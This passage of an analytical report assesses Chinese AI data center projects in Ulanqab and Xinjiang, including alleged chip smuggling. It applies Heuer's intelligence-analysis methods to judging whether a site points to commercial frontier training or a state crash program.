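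Less is known about Z.ai's site. ServerNews reports that it will have one gigawatt of capacity and use only Chinese chips, and The Star places it in the north or northwest without naming a city. The Chinese chips are slight evidence that the site is meant for inference, though a company that can't get enough Nvidia chips may train on whatever it can buy.

The wind-turbine maker Envision owns Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab and rents it out. The company announced that the campus had entered operation on August 6, 2026, and Global Times (2026) described it as completed. Tan and colleagues, who visited the campus, reported that Envision had delivered only the first 120 megawatts. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* still lists the site as under construction.

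Its final size is also uncertain. Tan and colleagues give up to 800 megawatts of IT power over four phases, while Envision told Global Times that it planned 2 gigawatts in total. Gerke's *Riesige Rechenzentren entstehen in der Inneren Mongolei* gives a design limit of 3 gigawatts for the electrical connection. Cooling and power losses cannot explain a gap that wide, so the larger figures probably include later expansion.

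Envision also claims that the campus can support a million graphics processors. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, more than the four phases would provide. The first 120 megawatts could power about 86,000. Nobody has published the number of processors installed. One analyst quoted by Global Times spoke of synchronized training on up to a million chips, but no tenant has announced plans to do this.

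| Project | Planned | Built | Equipped with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 1 GW, partly rented | No figure published | No figure published; probably some machines in rented halls |
| Z.ai | About 1 GW | No figure published | No figure published |
| Envision Galaxy Campus | 800 MW to 3 GW, depending on the source | 120 MW by August 2026 | No figure published |

The planned figures add up to 2.8 to 5 gigawatts, while the only completed capacity with a published figure is 120 megawatts. The total might also count the same halls twice, because DeepSeek plans to rent some of its gigawatt and could do so at Galaxy.

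### Who uses VNET Bayin?

VNET's ownership of the Bayin campus is well documented. The company announced a signing ceremony with the city government in March 2024. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the likely user and owner of the chips, but marks both claims as speculative.

ByteDance would be a sensible guess for the tenant of almost any large rented campus. But its expected share of the capacity held by the five largest technology companies is only about 39 percent, so any given megawatt of that capacity is more likely to belong to one of the other four. ByteDance's new subsidiary in Ulanqab strengthens the guess a little, because it shows that the company is expanding in the city, but it doesn't show which campus the company is using.

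The evidence linking the campus to AI is stronger. According to Epoch AI, VNET has described the campus as oriented to large language models and as handling requests related to training. A landlord usually agrees on power density and cooling with a large customer, so VNET should know whether its halls are for AI, though it also has a reason to emphasize AI to investors. "Related to training" could equally mean pretraining a flagship model or adapting small models for business customers, and the same tenant may run inference in the next hall.

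Ulanqab's official computing total raises some doubt about how full the campus is. Epoch AI's estimate of 123,000 H100-equivalents for VNET Bayin equals about 122,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision. That would be nearly three-quarters of the 165,000 petaflops running in the whole city in June, yet Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centers. Alibaba's sites may hold slower chips or ordinary servers, the official count may be incomplete, or VNET's finished halls may not yet have all the chips that Epoch AI assumes.

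A ByteDance job advertisement naming the Bayin park or a VNET filing identifying the customer would strengthen the link. Until such evidence appears, an analyst can reasonably treat the campus as an AI site where some training happens, and ByteDance as its most likely tenant. The public record doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model there.

### The Xinjiang tenders

The largest published plans for restricted chips came from outside the eight hubs. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that companies aimed to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts. Its reporters pieced the plans together from investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to skybrian's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, which reproduces parts of the article. The chips were H100s and H200s, which companies could not legally buy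 for use in China without American licenses.

Tom's Hardware puts the number of data centers at 39, mostly in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. About 70 percent of the capacity, or some 80,500 chips, would go into one state-owned compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang (not the trading city of Yiwu near Shanghai). At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips would need about 113 megawatts. If a fast network joined them into one cluster, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 180 days.

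The documents also contain signs of a rental business. The energy company Nyocor planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s. According to The Decoder, it would lease the first 250 servers to Infinigence AI, which wants to supply computing as a utility. A renter like Infinigence could divide the machines among many customers, so the total number of chips in the Yiwu compound doesn't show that anyone planned to use them for one job.

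Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 restricted chips, or even that smaller numbers had gone to centralized sites. The documents did not explain how the companies would obtain the chips, and the companies declined to comment. Two senior officials from the Biden administration estimated that China had about 25,000 such chips, far too few for the plans.

That estimate now looks low. The low end of Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggled capacity is 290,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the Xinjiang plans required. A shortage of restricted chips is therefore a weaker reason to doubt the plans than it was in 2025. But no known published record shows a large delivery to Yiwu, so an analyst should count the 80,500 chips as planned, not installed.

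The developers may have named Nvidia chips because they wanted them, or because an impressive plan helped them get land and electricity. Local officials offered subsidies and free electricity quotas. A secret state project would be unlikely to name banned chips in documents that reporters could read. Still, people familiar with American smuggling investigations told Bloomberg that they had not known about the construction in Xinjiang, so published records can reveal a large project that officials looking for the same chips have missed.

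### Alleged Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from shipping to China. PhoneArena puts the alleged number at 2,000 to 2,300. Buyers supposedly had the chips installed in data centers in Southeast Asia, then took the servers apart and sent them to China under false descriptions. The operation relied on eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

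Nvidia called this kind of smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of such sham data centers. PhoneArena reports that DeepSeek denied using Blackwell chips and said it was training the model on Nvidia H800s and Huawei 910Cs.

Two months later, a senior Trump administration official made a similar allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips and that the chips were probably together at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported that Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not immediately respond. Telegraph India's article of the same title reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances. The December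 denial concerned the earlier report, and no public response from DeepSeek to the official's claim has surfaced.

The official may have had intelligence that the government couldn't publish, but outsiders can't check it. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. That makes it more likely that the chips were used, but a trace in a finished model wouldn't show whether they were in Ulanqab or Malaysia. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that Chinese practitioners at the industry conference said frontier training still depended largely on Blackwell-class hardware, which companies accessed through partners abroad.

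If The Information's numbers are right, the chips would be very hard to find by looking for large buildings. They would need less than 5 megawatts but equal roughly 5,000 H100s, nearly twice the number estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final training run. The most important machines in Inner Mongolia could therefore occupy a small part of one rented hall.

### Telling training from other uses

An order for a fast site-wide network would be the record most likely to identify a large training site, because inference rarely needs such a network. An order for enough switches and optical cable to connect 50,000 accelerators at a named site would be strong evidence of training. No such order has surfaced for the Ulanqab projects.

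| Record | Can it tell training from inference or cloud work? | What happens if the project is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Yes, if it states the purpose or describes one large network | The buyer can purchase privately |
| Lease or investor filing | Rarely, though it may identify an AI tenant | The tenant can use an unlisted landlord or an obscure subsidiary |
| Energy review or permit | No | Officials can withhold it, but the site still needs power equipment |
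| Job advertisement | Sometimes, if it describes the computing work | The employer can recruit privately |
| Chip order | Sometimes, from the type of chip | The buyer can use intermediaries, though suppliers may still talk |
| Customs or enforcement finding | Rarely | A foreign government may still find the shipment |

Chip orders and job advertisements are the next best evidence of use. A chip order may show the kind of work but not the location. A job advertisement may give the location without the amount of computing, so the two are most useful together. Permits are useful for size and timing but provide almost no evidence about training.

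A secret project could most easily avoid tenders and job advertisements, since the people running it decide whether to publish them. They have less control over foreign suppliers and investigators, but those groups' records are less useful if the project relies on domestic chips, which need not cross a border. An analyst therefore can't expect customs findings to reveal a site full of Huawei hardware.

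Missing records are weak evidence of secrecy because many commercial sites also leave few records. For example, published reports don't name the two customers at Galaxy Campus, even though Envision promotes the campus to the press.

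## Judging a new site against the program

An analyst who has collected records and images of a new site still has to work out what they mean together, and most of that evidence would look the same whatever the site was for. Heuer wrote about this kind of problem for CIA analysts in articles collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). His main advice is to compare every reasonable explanation at once, because evidence for a favorite often fits its rivals just as well.

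### Comparing three explanations

A large new complex in a hub could be an ordinary data center, a commercial frontier training site or a crash program. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer puts the possible explanations in the columns of a table and each piece of evidence in a row. For each row, the analyst asks how likely that evidence would be if each explanation were true.

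Evidence that fits every hypothesis about equally well has no diagnostic value. Heuer compares it to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. A new substation likewise doesn't help show what a site is for.

Heuer recommends looking for evidence that would be surprising if an explanation were true. An analyst who already suspects a crash program can easily find evidence that fits, such as cheap state land, a dedicated power line, domestic chips, a landlord that supplies the army and officials at the opening ceremony, but all of this could also be true of a bank's backup center. A building that can supply only 2.5 kilowatts to each cabinet is very unlikely to be training a frontier model, even if officials attended its opening.

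The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, call this method perhaps the best known of its kind. But Heuer's table ranks explanations mainly by the evidence against them and leaves out how common each one was to begin with. A covert program that leaves no traces would rank well because no evidence would count against it.

Heuer covers this missing part in another chapter, *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, with a fighter plane problem. In an area where 85 percent of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15 percent Cambodian, a pilot reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter. In tests, he identifies planes correctly 80 percent of the time. In 100 such encounters, he would correctly report 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones, so only 12 of his 29 "Cambodian" reports, or 41 percent, would be right. Most people,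 however, conclude that the attacker was probably Cambodian.

### A worked example

The same arithmetic works for data centers. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 20 of 1,000 facilities are frontier training sites, and that 80 percent of the frontier sites and 20 percent of the rest have dense power and heavy cooling. Among sites with that equipment, 60 percent of the frontier sites and 3 percent of the others have ordered a single fast network for tens of thousands of accelerators.

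| Sites that remain | Frontier sites | Other sites | Chance that one of them is a frontier site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Those with dense power and heavy cooling | 16 | 196 | About 7.5% |
| Those that also ordered the network | 9.6 | 5.9 | About 62% |

Dense power is four times as common at frontier sites as at ordinary ones, but ordinary sites are so numerous that most sites with dense power are still ordinary. The network order is much stronger evidence because it is 20 times as common at frontier sites.

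An analyst can get the same result by multiplying odds. The starting odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 4 and then by 20 gives odds of 80 to 49, which is a probability of 80/129, or about 62 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 5 of the 1,000 facilities were frontier sites, the same two features would give about 29 percent. If 50 were, they would give about 81 percent. No one has published the true number. The official count of 42 accelerator clusters with at least ten thousand chips, out of more than 1,000 known facilities, suggests a few percent. But some of those clusters serve ordinary customers, and a laboratory can train a strong model on fewer chips. A sensible estimate would therefore be a range calculated from several starting figures.

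China has no past cases to count for a crash program, so the starting estimate has to be a personal judgment. An analyst should still write it down as a number. Heuer describes an analyst who wrote in an article that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week," meaning a chance of about 30 percent. A colleague who had helped prepare the article put the chance at about 80 percent, yet both had thought they agreed.

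### Related features count once

Multiplying odds is valid only if the features are independent, meaning that among sites of the same kind, one feature is no more common where the other is present. Visible features of data centers often aren't independent, because one design choice produces several of them.

Suppose that dense racks, liquid cooling and large chillers always occur together, because hot racks need the other two, and that each is present at 80 percent of frontier sites and 20 percent of the rest. Together they are one piece of evidence, so seeing all three multiplies the odds that a site is a frontier site by four only once, which raises the chance from 2 to 7.5 percent. An analyst who multiplied the odds by four for each feature would get about 57 percent.

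Features can also partly overlap. In the worked example, the 3 percent applied to ordinary sites that already had dense power. Suppose instead that 60 percent of *all* frontier sites and 3 percent of *all* other sites ordered the network, and that only sites with dense power did so. Twelve frontier sites and about 29 others would then have both features, and the chance that a site with both is a frontier site would be 29 percent instead of 62. So the analyst needs to know how common each new feature is among sites that have all the features counted before it.

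News reports can depend on each other too. Several outlets carried Bloomberg's account of DeepSeek's plans in Ulanqab, but they all relied on the same unnamed sources. Heuer points out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that many related reports may be no more informative than one. A satellite image of the site would add more than another such article, because it doesn't rely on those sources.

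### What each indicator is worth

Few observations help determine both whether a new site is a frontier site or ordinary cloud computing and whether it is part of a crash program or commercial building. The first depends on the machines and the work they do, and the second on who decides what the machines are for.

The ratings in the table are reasoned judgments, because no one has measured how often these features occur. The last five rows are proposed ways to recognize a crash program, and we found no published test of them.

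| Observation | Frontier site or ordinary cloud? | Crash program or commercial building? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote site, new substation, cheap state land | No value | No value |
| Dense power and heavy cooling | Moderate against storage, weak against inference | No value |
| More than 200 megawatts for one user | Weak to moderate | No value |
| Order for one fast network across tens of thousands of accelerators | Strong | No value |
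| Job advertisement for keeping thousands of accelerators on one task at the site | Moderate to strong | No value |
| AI laboratory confirmed as tenant | Moderate, since it may only serve users there | Weak evidence for commercial building |
| Construction much faster than at neighboring sites | Weak | Moderate |
| Large, well-connected accelerator cluster idle for months | Moderate evidence against a frontier site | Moderate evidence against a crash program |
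| Officials take chips from paying customers | Weak | Strong |
| One state customer rents accelerators at many sites | Weak to moderate | Moderate to strong |
| Several landlords cancel AI leases at about the same time | No value | Moderate |
| National officials let selected sites skip approvals | No value | Moderate |
| A project vanishes from public records while work continues | Weak | Weak to moderate |

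A strong result in one column should not affect the other. A site-wide network order might make it likely that a complex in Ulanqab will train a frontier model, but Alibaba or ByteDance would need the same network for a purely commercial project.

### Signs of a crash program

The clearest sign of a crash program would be officials taking chips from paying customers, which is close to what the term means. Chinese companies want more accelerators than they can buy, so if officials ordered a cloud company to give up tens of thousands of them, its customers would notice the lost service even if nobody announced the order. Officials may also remove chips for other reasons, as under the reported ban on foreign chips in state-funded projects, so it matters where the chips go next. If chips from several companies went to one state user, that would be hard to explain as industrial policy.

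A single state customer at many sites differs from a single state landlord. State carriers own halls across the hubs, and public bodies rent ordinary servers in many cities, so neither is unusual by itself. It would be unusual for one public body to rent accelerator halls in several hubs and link them with private fiber.

One canceled lease usually has an ordinary explanation, such as a tenant that couldn't get chips or a landlord that finished late. An analyst should look more closely if several landlords lose AI tenants within a few months while demand is high and the halls keep drawing power. A large loss of this kind at GDS or VNET would probably appear in the company's filings.

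A county may skip approvals at one site only because it badly wants the investment. It would mean more if national officials exempted a group of sites from a check that they still enforced on everyone else. A project can also disappear from a permit database because the developer gave up or because a government redesigned its website. A satellite image can help show whether the project was abandoned, since that would leave an empty lot. If the record is gone but the halls are still going up, someone may be hiding the project. But officials who dislike foreign press coverage might also remove records of commercial projects, so the evidence is still fairly weak.

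The spending figures for 2026 fit commercial building better than a crash program. Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital expenditures in the second quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Presumably they expected customers to pay for it later. A state program could run alongside this spending, but it isn't necessary to explain the surge.

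### False alarms

An analyst who demands more evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more frontier sites. In the worked example, checking every site with dense power would mean investigating 212 sites, 196 of them ordinary, and would still miss 4 of the 20 frontier sites. Waiting for the network order as well would cut the list to about 15 sites, 6 of them ordinary, but would miss more than half of the frontier sites.

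Some false alarms about mobilization come from adding up announcements. Strider and SCSP compared their total of 750 exaflops with an official AI target of 105 exaflops for 2025, about a seventh as much, and concluded that China would exceed the target. But only about 350 of the 750 exaflops were at sites that had at least partly opened. The target was also probably at 32-bit precision, while many of the sites' figures were at 16-bit. Strider and SCSP convert the target by doubling it, to 210 exaflops. Using the ratio of 7.6 that best reconciles the official totals, it would be about 800. The operating sites therefore had between 44 and 167 percent of the converted target. Strider and SCSP name planned capacity and numerical precision as the main reasons for the gap, but their summary leaves this out.

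Other false alarms come from mistaking state encouragement for central command. The same report calls the construction of AI data centers a "state-directed campaign", but it also found that the central government had published no overall policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. It traced 228 companies, 77 government bodies (most of them local) and 13 universities or research institutes as owners, operators or technology suppliers. Someone would have to coordinate this many separate owners before they could work toward one model. Irene and Nick cite a newspaper under the industry ministry that listed poor coordination between regions among the program's main problems.

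The Chinese government may have a motive for a crash program to build AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes AGI as a goal that the government shares with the country's companies and institutes. But a government can want AGI and still leave companies to pursue it for profit. To show that the government has gone further, an analyst would need evidence that officials had overridden those companies' plans.

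Detailed stories can make a crash program seem more likely than it is. Suppose an analyst believes that the state is gathering chips, that it has chosen Ulanqab, that a wind-turbine company is the cover and that a famous laboratory will run the machines. If each part had a 70 percent chance of being true given the parts before it, the whole story would have only a 24 percent chance. Heuer notes that people tend to average such probabilities instead of multiplying them, so they find the story more convincing with each plausible detail, even though each one makes it less likely.

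### Misses

Analysts can also make the opposite error of dismissing a site too quickly, often because they believe the hubs are empty. Everlyn and colleagues call this belief one of two "lazy assumptions" about Chinese data centers (the other is that China is big). Reports of idle capacity mostly concern older buildings and small local centers, not new campuses with a single large tenant, which are the kind of site that deserves attention.

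Leased halls are easy to miss because the tenant's name may not appear in any public record. Sites below 100 megawatts are also easy to miss, and Epoch AI has warned that together they could hold a lot of AI computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

A laboratory may also train its model across linked sites, none of which looks important alone. Epoch AI's inventory doesn't show which sites are linked, because it groups neighboring buildings into one data center whether or not a network connects them. And Chinese companies may do some of their most important training abroad, which a search of the hubs would miss.

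An analyst working from a checklist of hub sites can forget rented halls, linked sites and foreign data centers unless each has its own entry. Heuer describes a similar failure in an experiment where experienced mechanics estimated why 100 cars might not start. Some saw a full diagram of causes, and others saw one with three of the main branches missing. The second group should have moved all the missing cases into "other problems", but they moved only half of them.

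### Could a large site stay hidden?

There is a strong case that very large sites are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, gigawatt sites need large outdoor cooling equipment and thousands of construction workers from many organizations. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch AI therefore considers comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb program, somewhat misleading. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that public satellite images already show the power lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much electricity as these sites.

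But this argument is about location. The campuses in Ulanqab are publicly visible, so a crash program there would need to hide only what its buildings were for.

A hidden cluster might not need a new building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares several ways to hide a large accelerator cluster. It finds underwater sites technically feasible but very demanding, and concludes that ordinary industrial buildings would be easier to use. The equipment could arrive in normal shipments, and staff could come and go without raising suspicion. This is a brief, general and untested judgment, but it makes sense. A modern AI hall that another company has already built would be easier still, since the power and cooling are in place.

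Smaller sites are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is about the size needed for the final training run of Kimi K3, by the estimate given earlier. The paper also found that Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. It was looking for large sites, so a broader search would find more, but a small cluster could still easily go unnoticed.

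A gigawatt-scale program would be harder to hide, even in existing halls. One gigawatt of IT power can run about 700,000 H100s, roughly a third of all the AI computing that China probably had at the end of 2025. Taking over that much wouldn't change satellite images, but it would deprive many companies of machines they were using. Customers would complain, prices would rise and leases would end early. A program that builds less has to take more from others, which makes market evidence more useful. This argument doesn't apply to a program that needs only a few thousand chips.

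Chip sales may also leave a trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This helps less in China, where smugglers have supplied many of the foreign chips and outsiders cannot get Huawei's sales records.

A government could also supply power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate enough electricity for 100,000 H100s. This seems an expensive way to hide something that could sit in a rented hall, but a government that cares more about secrecy than cost could still choose it.

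### When finding nothing means something

Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. India had hidden its preparations, so the lack of visible ones was poor evidence that no test was coming. Heuer uses this case to distinguish unproven explanations from disproved ones. He suggests asking whether the evidence would realistically be visible if the explanation were true.

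In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a large military complex near the capital may conceal an AI data center. He says that he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that a covert program would try to hide it. That is a fair reason not to reject the idea outright, but it doesn't make the idea more likely. An ordinary military command center would also show no sign of AI computing, so if a covert program would hide its computing, the lack of evidence doesn't favor either explanation.

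Relying on a baseline can make an analyst easier to deceive. Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, concludes from psychological research that deception seldom fails when it fits what the target already believes. An analyst who expects every complex in a hub to be an ordinary cloud site would be easy to fool with a cloud company's sign on the gate. The best protection is to test the cloud explanation as rigorously as the others, for example by checking whether the supposed cloud company has sold any service from the site.

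### Dating the baseline

The baseline itself also changes. A hall full of accelerators in Ulanqab would have been remarkable in 2022 but was ordinary by mid-2026.

Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 80 percent of frontier sites have dense power and heavy cooling in both 2022 and 2026. Only 5 percent of ordinary sites have them in 2022, but the share in Ulanqab reaches 80 percent by 2026. If 2 percent of all sites are frontier sites, finding this equipment would raise the chance that a site is one of them to about 25 percent in 2022, but leave it at 2 percent in 2026. An analyst still using the 2022 baseline would be alarmed by any site where a cloud company had installed ordinary AI servers.

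The starting figure has probably changed as well. Frontier laboratories had little reason to be in Ulanqab in 2022, and several now have projects there. The old baseline therefore makes common equipment look too significant and a frontier laboratory's presence too unlikely. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Standards for size and speed also become outdated. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a site that held the record in mid-2024 would have an eighth of the record power by the end of 2026. Everlyn and colleagues say that Chinese builders now routinely finish 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months, so a one-year schedule is no longer a sign of unusual haste.

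Analysts tend to update too little even when they know things have changed. In an experiment Heuer cites, people were given an arbitrary starting number and estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who started from 10 percent gave an average answer of 25 percent, while those who started from 65 percent gave an average of 45 percent. Heuer suggests setting the old estimate aside and working out a new one, though he admits no experiment shows this works.

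It also helps to decide in advance what would change the assessment, because that makes it harder to explain away an awkward event later. CSET has built a prototype "watchboard" for monitoring Chinese AI, using data on people, institutions and research. An analyst could keep a similar list for the hubs, dating each figure and noting what would make it obsolete. For Ulanqab in late 2026, the list might include the number of accelerators DeepSeek has installed, any order for a site-wide network, and any large AI tenant that loses its halls to a state customer.
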